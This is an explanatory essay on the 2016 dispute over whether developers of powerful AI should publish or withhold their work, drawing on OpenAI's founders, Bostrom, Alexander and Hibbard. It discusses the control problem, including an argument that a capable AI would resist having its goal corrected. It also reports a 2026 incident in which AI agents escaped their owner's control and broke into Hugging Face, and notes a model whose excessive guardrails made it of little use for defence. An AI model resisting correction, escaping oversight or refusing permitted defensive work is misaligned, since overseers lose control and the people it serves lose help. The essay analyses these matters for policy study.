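# Secrecy or open release for powerful AI: the 2016 argument and what has happened since

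## OpenAI's launch and what "open" meant in 2016

In December 2015, a group of entrepreneurs and researchers launched OpenAI, a non-profit artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that planned to share its results with the world. The launch began a public dispute over whether it is safest for developers of very powerful AI to publish everything about a system, publish some of it, or keep it secret. The founders believed AI would be safer spread among many people than controlled by one company. Critics replied that publication would also give careless and malicious people access to the technology, and would leave less time to make it safe. The two sides set out most of their arguments during 2016, years before today's chatbots and software agents.

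### The launch

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the announcement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December 2015. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at the new laboratory. Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, became research director. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups. Seven other engineers and scientists completed the founding team.

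Nine donors backed the project, among them Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud computing arm. According to the announcement, they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The figure was Musk's idea; Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. In an email of 22 November 2015, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number" to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. OpenAI (2024) later reported that the non-profit had received much less than $1 billion, with under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, though it published those numbers while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk.

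Google and Facebook were the natural comparison because a few large companies then led the field. Levy (2015), in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*, listed Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and even Toyota as companies scrambling to hire AI researchers. The rival that OpenAI's founders worried about most was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and the next day the founders raised every salary by $100,000. In a message congratulating the staff, Musk told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

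Brockman and Sutskever wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. This encouraged publication but did not require it, and Altman had already told Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing which work to open-source. The Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024) quotes a 2016 filing with the US tax authority in which OpenAI went a little further. It undertook to release research results regularly and to share software under open source licences, while keeping ownership of its intellectual property. It could do both because an open source licence is a permission that the owner of the code grants to everyone.

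*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's press release on launch day, including the goal of AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", without "safely". A critic quoted the shorter form on 17 December, so OpenAI may have changed the wording within a week. Safety was the goal's only stated limit on how widely to spread AI, and the shorter version omits it.

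### Why the debate belongs to 2016

The first two texts appeared in December 2015, within a week of each other. Nearly everything else came in the following year, including the first academic treatment, the long magazine reports and the founders' private answers to their critics. In order:

- On 11 December 2015 Musk and Altman explained their plan in Levy's interview, which ran in the online technology magazine Backchannel.
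- On 17 December 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published the best-known attack on the plan, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).
- On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk the essay and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour.
- On 16 March 2016 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin defended open source AI against Alexander, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*.
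- In April 2016 Wired magazine published a long report on OpenAI. Its fact checker had asked Brockman in March whether the laboratory was giving away all of its research, and Brockman had drafted a qualified answer.
- By 4 May 2016 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had released a working paper, as a link in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) shows. This was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016).
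- On 3 August 2016 the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued for a compromise between openness and secrecy, in *Clopen AI*.
- On 10 October 2016 The New Yorker ran Tad Friend's profile of Altman, who saw, in the summary by SFist (2016), an AI apocalypse "far along the horizon".

Bostrom's paper is often dated 2017, because the journal Global Policy accepted it in December 2016 and printed it the following May. Its descriptions of "current" laboratory practices are from early 2016. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly.

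The participants were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, had brought rapid progress in recognising images and speech. MIT Technology Review's reporter, who spent launch week at the field's main conference in Montreal, thought that even toddler-like intelligence would require much more than this. Friend's examples of the state of the art, in the extracts from the New Yorker profile that Gruber (2023) reprinted, include a pop song that a program composed in the style of the Beatles, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users quickly taught to post racist slogans. One of OpenAI's immediate goals was a household robot that could set and clear a table.

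### What a laboratory can be open about

Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", because he found the usual division of laboratories into open and secretive too coarse. A laboratory may share its scientific findings, source code, training data or safety methods, and it may disclose what its systems can do or what it intends to do with them. It can do some of these without doing the others. For instance, a company might announce that it has built a system that can design drugs but reveal nothing about how the system works.

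Krakovna sorted the list into technical information, which covers papers, data and code, and strategic information, which covers goals, forecasts, timelines and matters such as who sits on an ethics board. Krakovna also suggested that a developer could publish the code that specifies a system's goal, so that outsiders could judge that goal, while withholding the code that makes the system good at achieving it.

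Bostrom used the unqualified word "open" to mean releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. No laboratory was as open as possible. As an extreme example, Bostrom imagined one with microphones and webcams always on, so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings.

The leading companies were already fairly open by the more modest standard. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, the Chinese search company, regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Staff and interns who changed employers also took knowledge with them. Companies that worked mainly on applications tended to be more secretive.

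Bostrom argues that businesses give away their research mainly because it helps them hire. AI researchers build their reputations by publishing, and the most talented young ones have the most to gain from showing what they can do, so a company that forbids publication has trouble hiring them. A firm can also profit from free software if it sells something that goes with it, such as technical support. Open research was therefore already an existing practice when OpenAI launched. OpenAI promised more of it, without a commercial motive, and chose a name that reflected the promise.

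### Papers, code, parameters and services

Much of the confusion in later arguments comes from using "open" to mean four different things. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how developers make a modern AI model. Programmers write code that defines a network of simple calculations and a procedure for training it. They run the procedure on a large body of data, often using thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its outputs. The final numbers are called parameters, or weights, and most of what the model can do depends on them.

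Publishing research means describing the method, as in a paper for the Montreal conference. Readers learn how the system works but must build it themselves. Krakovna pointed out that researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from the paper alone, because the results depend so much on settings that the original team tuned by trial and error, and on differences between computers.

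Releasing code saves other people the work of writing it. In November 2015, Google released the code for TensorFlow, a set of tools for building and training neural networks. Anyone who downloads such code still needs data and computing power to train a capable model.

Releasing the parameters removes that step too. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. Users can run it on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes, and DeepSeek cannot take back the copies. People often call such models "open source", and Fortune (2025) noted that DeepSeek describes R1 this way. The phrase comes from ordinary software, where it means that programmers reveal their code as well as the finished program. It fits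 AI models badly, because a developer can release the parameters while keeping the training data and the training code private.

When a developer offers a model as a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, people get its answers but not the model itself. The model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor what people ask, set limits and cut off customers. In its 2024 post, OpenAI counts such access as a way of spreading the benefits of AI. It cites Lifespan, a Rhode Island hospital group that used the company's GPT-4 model to rewrite surgical consent forms from a college reading level to a sixth-grade one.

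People writing about openness in 2016 mostly had research and code in mind. Bostrom's working definition does not mention trained parameters. Krakovna wrote of "all the code required to run" a human-level system, and Alexander described a careless developer who downloads the plans and puts them in a supercomputer. In both descriptions, anyone with the code and a big enough computer has the AI.

The dispute has since moved to model parameters, or weights. In an October 2022 email that Willison (2026) reproduces, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a language model able to "run locally on consumer hardware". By early 2025 OpenAI had drawn back from much of its early openness, and a member of the public asked Altman about "releasing some model weights" and whether the company would return to that openness, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong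 Side of History” Regarding Open Source*. Musk sued over the company's departure from its original mission, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The shift affects how far the old arguments still apply. Bostrom reasoned that if everyone had the same algorithms, the remaining differences between developers would come from computing power and data. Someone who downloads trained weights doesn't need the training data, and needs only enough computing power to run the model, which is usually far less than it took to train. An open-weight release can therefore give a capability to people who couldn't have obtained it from the code alone.

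### Three terms from the 2016 texts

Bostrom divided the long-term dangers of AI into two problems. One is the control problem, which is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. Programmers know a mild form of it, since a computer follows its instructions even when they contain mistakes. A powerful system with a badly specified aim could cause a catastrophe even if nobody meant any harm.

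The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions that advanced AI empowers use it for the common good. Solving the control problem does not solve the political one, because a perfectly obedient system will also obey a tyrant. Openness may help with one problem and worsen the other, and the founders and their critics often disagreed about which problem deserved more weight.

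A hard takeoff is a jump from weak to superhuman AI that happens too fast for people to respond during it. In Alexander's illustration, a toy system as smart as a cow on 1 January has begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February. The term refers only to the speed of the change, so a person can expect a hard takeoff and still believe it is decades away.

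## The case for giving advanced AI to everyone

OpenAI's founders believed that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Before the launch, Altman wrote in a pair of blog posts, *Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* (2015), that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity and that progress towards it could "go vertical". Musk told a 2014 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". They proposed to give the technology away because they feared a single owner more than they feared many. This was unusual, since people who consider a technology this dangerous usually want to restrict it.

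*Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a biography of Musk that describes a series of dinners on how to counter Google and make AI safer. In May 2015 Musk also met President Obama and suggested regulation. By Musk's account, Obama understood the risk but was not going to act on it. Musk and Altman then decided, at a small dinner in Palo Alto, to found a laboratory. They discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided on many because the systems would check one another. Musk wanted "a Linux version of AI", after the free operating system that no single company controls.

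### The argument in order

The founders gave their reasons piecemeal, in interviews with Levy and Vanity Fair in 2015 and in a conversation that Y Combinator published in September 2016. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Keeping a technology secret has seldom worked, so a sole owner of advanced AI would probably not stay the sole owner.
2. If only one party is to have advanced AI, nobody has an acceptable way of deciding which party.
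3. Humanity survives its bad members because none of them is vastly stronger than everyone else. A sole owner of advanced AI would be.
4. If many people have advanced AI, the well-meaning majority will use it to contain the occasional bad actor.

Therefore, developers should spread advanced AI as widely as they can, as an extension of each person's will.

The claim about secrecy suggests that exclusive ownership is unstable, and the claims about choosing an owner and about unequal strength suggest that it is undesirable. Even if all three are true, wide ownership could still be a disaster. Only the claim that the majority will restrain the bad actors gives a reason to think wide ownership is safe, so the case depends mostly on that claim.

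### Why a sole owner would not stay the only one

Musk gave his fullest account of this point in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), an interview for Y Combinator. A company that builds an incredibly powerful AI may have no intention of misusing it, but that offers little protection, because a dictator could steal the AI or a government could send its intelligence agency to take it. Musk called this "a very unstable situation" because nobody can know who will end up in control.

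The case for open release has some support from computer security, where specialists have long distrusted "security by obscurity", meaning protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws parallels between that debate and the one over transparency in AI, but also identifies difficulties that are new to AI. One important difference is that a bank can publish the design of its lock and keep the key, while a laboratory that publishes a complete AI system gives away what it was guarding.

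Secrecy can also fail without theft if other people work out the same thing for themselves. OpenAI now stresses this possibility. In its cybersecurity action plan, the company predicts that the most advanced hacking abilities will not stay within a few American laboratories for long, because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source alternatives improve. It expects AI with these abilities to become available worldwide almost regardless of what anyone does.

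The risk that others will steal or rediscover a system does not by itself justify giving it to everyone. A thief who copies a system raises the number of owners only from one to two, and a company that fears theft could spend its money on better security. Rivals take time to rediscover a system, and the first developer might use that time well. Musk's point supports open release only if security is likely to fail and the public would be safer owning the system than leaving it to its developer and the thief. The historical record can help us judge the first condition.

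### Google, Washington, Beijing or ISIS

Altman made his best-known remark about who should own advanced AI in a 2015 interview he gave with Musk, which *Open AI's Pitch to Trump* (Biddle, 2025) quotes. He was explaining why OpenAI meant to share its technology with the whole world instead of keeping it under American control. If only one person gets to have it, he asked, how does anyone decide whether that should be Google, the US government, the Chinese government or ISIS, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria?

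The list is persuasive because almost every reader will find at least one name on it intolerable, and readers in different countries will object to different names. Altman did not trust ordinary businesses with the job either. When Vanity Fair asked why OpenAI was not a for-profit company, he answered that the "misaligned incentives" would be bad for the world. He told Levy, in the extract that Slate Star Codex reprinted, that a non-profit could work for humanity's future without having to enrich shareholders.

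The founders' falling-out lends the argument some support. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, SecurityWeek reported, both he and Altman said they had wanted no one person to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks. Each side accused the other of having tried to control it. If two people who agreed on the danger could not trust each other with the technology, the rest of the world would probably struggle to agree on who should control it.

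Altman's question shows that any single choice from the list is hard to defend. But giving AI to everyone gives ISIS a copy too, along with Google and both governments. A reader who worries mainly about ISIS still needs a reason to think that the other copies will be enough to stop it.

OpenAI has since come closer to saying who should own advanced AI. In a March 2025 white paper, which Biddle describes, the company urged the Trump administration to "ensure that American-led AI prevails over CCP-led [Chinese Communist Party-led] AI". It proposed three tiers of countries, with the United States and its friends at the top and China excluded.

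### Strength relative to everyone else

Altman told Levy that AI should be available to all and should not become "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He later said a billion, but he offered neither number as an estimate. His point was about how much power one entity would have relative to everyone else. A violent person today can hurt a few people before others intervene, and even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Someone whose machine could do the work of all those soldiers and officials would not need their cooperation.

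On this view, how evenly AI was distributed would matter more than how powerful it became. If everyone's abilities grew by the same factor, nobody would gain an advantage, and the ordinary restraints on bad people would keep working. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, but that everyone would be able to use it instead of, say, only Google.

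Free code does not raise everyone by the same factor. Altman said that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Google could therefore combine everything OpenAI published with its own data and its much larger stock of computers, and keep the product to itself. Publication helps people who would otherwise have nothing, which may be very valuable, but it doesn't make them Google's equals.

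### Dr. Evil and the many good AIs

Levy raised an objection, asking whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil, the film villain, if he used its technology. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had "debated quite a bit".

Altman replied by comparing AI to ordinary life, where decent people far outnumber villains and can restrain them by acting together. He thought it far more likely that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor than that the world would be safe with one AI vastly stronger than anything else. If that one system went "off the rails", or if Dr. Evil got hold of it, he argued, there would be nothing to counteract it. Musk also told Levy, in a line Greenspun quotes, that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

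This is a claim about which world is less bad. Altman did not promise that Dr. Evil would do no harm, and Musk was even more guarded in the Y Combinator interview. He said he was not prescribing the spread of AI. He thought it was probably "the best of the available alternatives", and allowed that somebody else might come up with a better one. Read this way, the case is fairly robust, because a critic has to show that some particular form of concentration would be safer, not just that openness has dangers.

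The argument still depends on two assumptions that Altman left unstated. One is that people control their AIs. In Altman's comparison, good people restrain bad ones because they decide to, and their AIs would have to carry out those decisions. If nobody has solved the control problem, a million well-meaning owners may be running AIs that do something none of them wanted. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander complained that both Levy and the founders talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave". He doubted that anyone, Dr. Evil included, could control one.

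The other assumption is that defenders can notice an attack, work out what it is and respond before the damage is done. Human societies often manage this because most crimes are slow or small compared with the society that suffers them. In a hard takeoff, the first person to run a powerful system might become too powerful for anyone to stop before most people had theirs running. Even without a hard takeoff, some attacks may do damage faster than it can be repaired.

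An incident in July 2026 shows both the appeal of Altman's reasoning and a gap in it. AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face found that an American company's model had too many guardrails to be much use in its defence, and turned to an open Chinese model, which worked far better. Free access to a capable model therefore helped the defender, but the attackers were AI agents that had escaped their owner's control, a possibility Altman's comparison leaves out.

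### Musk's answer to the control problem

Musk had an unusual answer to the question of control. The launch announcement had said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", and he took this almost literally. In a passage of the Levy interview that Elektor quotes, he contrasted AI as "an extension of yourself" with "a large central intelligence that's kind of an other". He said that email, social media and phone apps already make people superhuman in effect, and that people think of these tools as part of themselves. He wanted AI to develop in the same direction.

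By September 2016 Musk had turned this into an engineering proposal. He told Altman that the weak point is the slow connection between brain and computer, because people exchange information with computers only by typing, talking and reading. A much faster link, he said, would let a person merge with AI. He compared the result to the cortex, which does the thinking, and the limbic system, which supplies instincts. The two occasionally disagree, but he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. He said that if anyone who wanted such a link could have one, there would be no separate machine to fear, "because we are the AI, collectively", and that this would also solve the control problem.

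Musk went further than Altman had with Levy. He argued that spreading AI would keep power from collecting in a few hands, and that merging with it would keep the machines obedient. He told Altman that the first "needs to be combined" with the second. By his own account, then, open release was only half of a plan, and the other half required a device that nobody had built. It is also unclear why a fast connection would determine whether the person or the AI is in control. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together over millions of years, and a new AI would have no such history.

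### Hibbard's defence of transparency

Hibbard's March 2016 essay defended a petition for transparency about how AI works and what its owners use it for, including a call for open source AI. It also answered Alexander's warning that published plans would help careless developers. Alexander had divided developers into Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who downloads Dr. Good's work and switches it on immediately.

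Hibbard thought that Dr. Amoral would struggle to do this, because the first AI with human-level abilities would need computing resources that only a few institutions have. The winner of the race to build it would already be using those resources fairly efficiently, so neither the amount of computing nor its efficiency could suddenly multiply. Intelligence also depends on knowledge, which a machine gains partly by interacting with the world, and that takes time. Hibbard concluded that a fast takeoff was unlikely. Early human-level systems would also be hard to hide, since outsiders could notice their use of resources and their interactions with the world. With help from AI, governments could find a secret project and stop it, provided that the public demanded it.

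Hibbard also argued from biology. Alexander had suggested that once researchers found the basic principles, reaching superintelligence might only require adding another zero to the number of simulated neurons. Hibbard pointed out that mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of about ten thousand, yet the number of links that typically separates one neuron from another stays at roughly 2.6, because each neuron in a larger brain has more connections. In a simple random network with the same property, ten times as many neurons would need about 24 times as many connections. If AI works like a brain, adding a zero is therefore harder than it sounds, though a 24-fold increase in connections is hardly a barrier.

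AI's reliance on scarce computing could undermine the founders' case. Musk and Altman wanted many people to have AIs, so that a multitude of equal AIs could restrain the bad ones. Hibbard expected "a few large AIs", because few institutions could afford the first ones and their owners would then pull ahead, using the AIs' intelligence to make money and the money to buy more intelligence. If he was right, publishing the code would not give most people an AI of their own, and there would be too few equal AIs to restrain the bad ones.

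Hibbard argued that publication gives people a way to check on the few who control AI. "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" he asked. His example was Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. He feared that AI companies might similarly have their systems slip persuasion into friendly conversation on behalf of advertisers and politicians. Alexander had trusted governments to regulate any such exploitation. Hibbard replied that companies find it easiest to bend the rules in their favour when the subject is too complicated for the public to follow.

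Hibbard's defence is therefore stronger than the founders' in one respect, since it can succeed even if AI stays concentrated. It is weaker in another, because scarce computing is a barrier only to building the first systems. If a developer releases a system's parameters, Dr. Amoral can use them without paying to build the system, which is the largest expense.

### From free code to a service

In private, the founders did not intend to stay fully open. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

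Altman still presents the choice much as he did in 2015. In *Our principles* (2026), he writes that either "a small handful of companies" will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has released some open models, called gpt-oss, but is among the laboratories that mainly keep their models closed. Altman now proposes to give everyone easy-to-use systems, with "a lot of compute power" behind them, through OpenAI's services. He gives this as a reason for the company's enormous spending on computers, in effect accepting Hibbard's point that giving people code does little for them without the computing power to run it.

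Offering AI as a service addresses Levy's question better than releasing the code, because OpenAI can refuse Dr. Evil or cut him off. But it is a weaker answer to the founders' other worries, because one company holds the model, a spy might steal it, and the public shares in its power only as long as the company allows. Altman concedes part of this when he writes that democratic processes, not AI laboratories alone, should settle the key decisions. He also says he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

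Later in 2026 he sounded less willing. He objected to people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", according to SiliconANGLE, which interpreted the remark as aimed at Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic. OpenAI also joined Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google in a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-source AI, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*.

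## The case against publishing how to build it

Alexander shared the founders' fear of advanced AI, but he thought their plan would cause the disaster they wanted to prevent. His essay on Slate Star Codex opens with a parable about atomic bombs. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells predicted a bomb that could fit in a handbag and wreck half a city. Alexander imagines that in 1920 some rich and clever people take the idea seriously and worry that the first country to build such a bomb will rule the world. They start their own research programme and learn that the bomb needs uranium, which is rare enough for one country to monopolise.

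So they look for a design that needs no uranium, and their physicists find one that anybody can build from the parts of a Model T Ford. But unless the builder gets it exactly right, it usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. Satisfied that nobody can now monopolise the bomb, the group posts instructions to every household in the world, and within a week explosions have destroyed both hemispheres.

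Nobody in the story means any harm. The group reasonably fears a monopoly, and its remedy prevents one, but ordinary people then make mistakes in the assembly and kill everyone. In 2016, Bostrom told Wired that dangerous AI was like a button that could do harm to the world, and that nobody should want to give such a button to everyone. Bostrom's button works as intended, so his remark covers people who mean harm as well as people who make mistakes, while Alexander worried mostly about the mistakes.

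### Why control comes first

Alexander doubted that anyone could control a superintelligent AI. If Dr. Evil ever managed it, he wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory". He considered the character of the person in charge secondary.

Alexander took his evidence from ordinary software. Google Maps has a fairly simple job, and Google's engineers had spent years improving it while tens of millions of people used it every day, but it still occasionally suggested a route over the edge of a cliff. Google can patch a mistake like that. A system more capable than its engineers might resist the patch, because changing its goal would stop it from achieving the goal it already has. Alexander compared this to aliens who land on Earth, explain that they designed humans to eat their own children, and offer to insert the missing gene. People would fight them even after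 learning what their designers had intended.

Testing a weaker AI first may not help much. A commenter called Daniel argued that if even a rat-level AI had many dangerous bugs, publishing the results would alert everyone and justify regulation. Alexander replied with an example from evolution. The urge to have sex reliably made flatworms, rats and monkeys reproduce, but it stopped being reliable when humans became clever enough to invent contraceptives. Nobody could have found that flaw by studying rats. Another commenter, Dirdle, added that each bug found and fixed in a simple system would look like a success and leave people too confident about the next system. These are good reasons to distrust early tests, though they don't show how often such flaws would occur.

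### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander proposed setting Dr. Evil aside and considering a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, the two developers Hibbard later discussed. Dr. Amoral isn't wicked, but he wants to finish first and doesn't worry that an AI could get out of control. He skips the years of testing, so he wins any fair race.

Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair. If the best researchers understood the danger, they would all join Dr. Good, and his team could build a long lead and use the extra time to work on safety. Publishing the plans gives up that lead, because the most careless person able to use them can then launch the system before Dr. Good has finished testing it.

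The risk that someone will build an unsafe system rises quickly with the number of people who have the plans. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of switching one on. With ten holders, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With a hundred it is 63%, and with a thousand it is nearly 100%. These figures assume that the holders decide independently, which people who have all read the same warnings would not quite do. But adding holders can reduce the total risk only if some of them can stop the others, which is what Altman was counting on.

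The founders understood the argument. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever tells Musk that if AI improves very suddenly and making it safe takes extra work, a laboratory that publishes everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build unsafe AI. Alexander had mentioned the hardware only in passing, when he imagined Dr. Amoral putting the plans in a supercomputer.

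### From horns to spears to nuclear weapons

Much of this depends on a hard takeoff, and Alexander's main reason to expect one was that something similar had already happened. He estimated that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only a few tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He imagined a scale of animal intelligence based on how much evolutionary work each level required, with nematode worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. On that scale, only a tenth of a point separates *Homo erectus*, which lions often ate, from modern humans, who have to pass laws to protect lions.

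He also thought that human intelligence had stopped where it did for trivial reasons. A bigger brain will not fit through the birth canal, for example, and faster-growing neurons might cause cancer. A computer has neither problem, hence his suggestion that researchers who had the basic principles might only need to add zeros to the number of neurons. Transport had gone the same way, he wrote: people needed all of history up to the nineteenth century to invent a vehicle as fast as a human, and four more years to invent one twice as fast. (He was not counting horses.)

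The best reply came from a commenter called gbdub, who pointed out that the people who built nuclear weapons were hardly more intelligent than people a few centuries earlier. Isaac Newton could probably have contributed to the Manhattan Project if somebody had brought him up to date. Technology had sped up because people share what they learn and build on it. This removes half of Alexander's evidence, since the short interval between spears and bombs reflects accumulated knowledge much more than intelligence.

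Alexander answered that greater intelligence makes knowledge accumulate faster, and that chimpanzees could have lived for a billion years without building a factory. A computer also thinks faster. Newton, alone in a workshop, might need a million years to start the Industrial Revolution, but a fast enough machine could do a million years of thinking in days or weeks. Another commenter, NN, objected that ideas need testing. Many clever people failed to fly before the Wright brothers succeeded, and physicists knew roughly how an atomic bomb might work before the American government paid to enrich the uranium. A machine that thinks quickly still has to wait for its experiments to finish. This objection seems right for aircraft and bombs, but it is weaker where the experiments are computer programs, as they are in much AI research.

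The point about brains is also weaker than it looks. A commenter called Ruben cited research suggesting that energy supply limits the size of human brains more than the width of the birth canal does, and computers need energy too. Another commenter, haishan, noted that simulating a thousand times as many neurons at the same speed takes at least a thousand times as much computing, so the extra zeros in the program could be very expensive.

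### Where openness helps and where it is disastrous

Alexander wrote that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because many developers will then end up with roughly equal systems and the main worry will be who owns them. If AI improves fast and is hard to control, he thought the plan would be a catastrophe. Speed and control are separate questions, so AI could also improve slowly and be hard to control, or improve fast and be easy to control.

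| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Openness helps. Many people own similar systems, and nobody can dominate the rest. | Openness cuts both ways. Careless people cause more accidents, but the early ones are survivable and outsiders can study them. |
| Fast takeoff | Openness arms villains. Whoever gets the published system running first may become too powerful to stop. | Openness is disastrous. The first careless developer may destroy everyone, and nobody has time to correct the mistake. |

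Alexander wrote only a few sentences about the scenario in which takeoff is fast and control is easy. If an AI could overtake the American military before the government noticed, and still obey its owner, then "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil" and should not give him the research. This is also the scenario in which the founders had most reason to fear a sole owner. Secrecy would leave the developer in sole control, but publication would start a race that the person with the biggest computer and the fewest scruples would probably win. Alexander considered the developer's monopoly the lesser evil. Publishing would not produce the balance of many equal AIs that the founders wanted, because the winner would be far ahead before most people had downloaded the research.

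He said even less about slow takeoff with difficult control. Daniel's proposal is strongest here, because systems fail while still too weak to do irreparable damage, and people who can inspect the code may work out why. Dirdle's worry also applies, since developers may learn to patch each failure without learning what caused it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to fit this scenario, since the company had time to defend itself.

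In the current text of his essay, Alexander only asks what would happen if progress were not slow and control not easy, without saying how likely he thought this disastrous combination was. He is more direct in a copy of the Slate Star Codex post on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies: "Unfortunately, I think we live in a different world". Early commenters on the blog quote other phrases that now appear only in that copy, so he probably softened the essay after publishing it.

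His conclusion doesn't depend on the blunter version. If human extinction would be a thousand times as bad as an AI monopoly, then a chance of about one in a thousand that progress is fast and control hard would be enough to outweigh the benefit of preventing a monopoly in every other case. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that publication would cause the extinction and secrecy would avoid it. If Dr. Amoral would soon have found the same method himself, secrecy would only delay him, and the calculation would be quite different.

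### Misuse, carelessness and competition

Arguments about openness often run together three dangers that have different causes and call for different remedies.

Levy raised the danger of deliberate misuse, in which somebody obtains a working AI and uses it to hurt people. Better control of the AI does not help, and may make matters worse, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner will also obey one who wants to do harm. The remedies are to keep the AI from such people or to defend against them.

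The danger in the Model T parable is that careless people with no bad intentions switch on something they cannot control. Some kinds of openness clearly help here. If Dr. Good publishes a method for making AI safe, Dr. Amoral may use it, at least if it takes him little time. In the comments, Alexander praised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit working on abstract theories of safe AI. He hoped that developers could quickly apply its results once they knew what advanced AI would look like, so that Dr. Good would lose less time. The commenter vV_Vv doubted this, arguing that nobody could work out how to control a machine before knowing how it would work.

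The danger of faster competition is that laboratories will cut back on testing because each is afraid that another will finish first. This can happen without any publication, since a laboratory only needs to know that it has a rival. At the end of his essay, Alexander said he had the impression from people in the field that the competition was heating up. He thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by people who wanted some safety research to happen before it was too late.

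Yet in the comments he said he would have been "pretty happy" with OpenAI if it had worked in secret to build the largest possible lead over Dr. Amoral. A secret OpenAI would not have helped careless developers, but it would still have added another laboratory to the race.

### One more competitor

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman argued that DeepMind had been so far ahead that it could stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but OpenAI gave it a credible rival. Two laboratories in this position can rush because of each other even if both care about safety. One skips some tests in case the other finishes first. The other notices, trusts itself more than its rival, and releases a system that is probably safe before it has made sure. Publishing the results makes this worse because it helps create more competitors, whom nobody has heard of and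 who may not care about safety at all.

The founders' emails support part of this, because they clearly show that OpenAI was racing. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that either OpenAI would hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind", which was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wanted urgency and a significant result within six to nine months. The emails don't show that DeepMind did less testing as a result. Hoffman offered no evidence that DeepMind would have used its lead to be careful, and Musk founded OpenAI partly because he doubted that it would.

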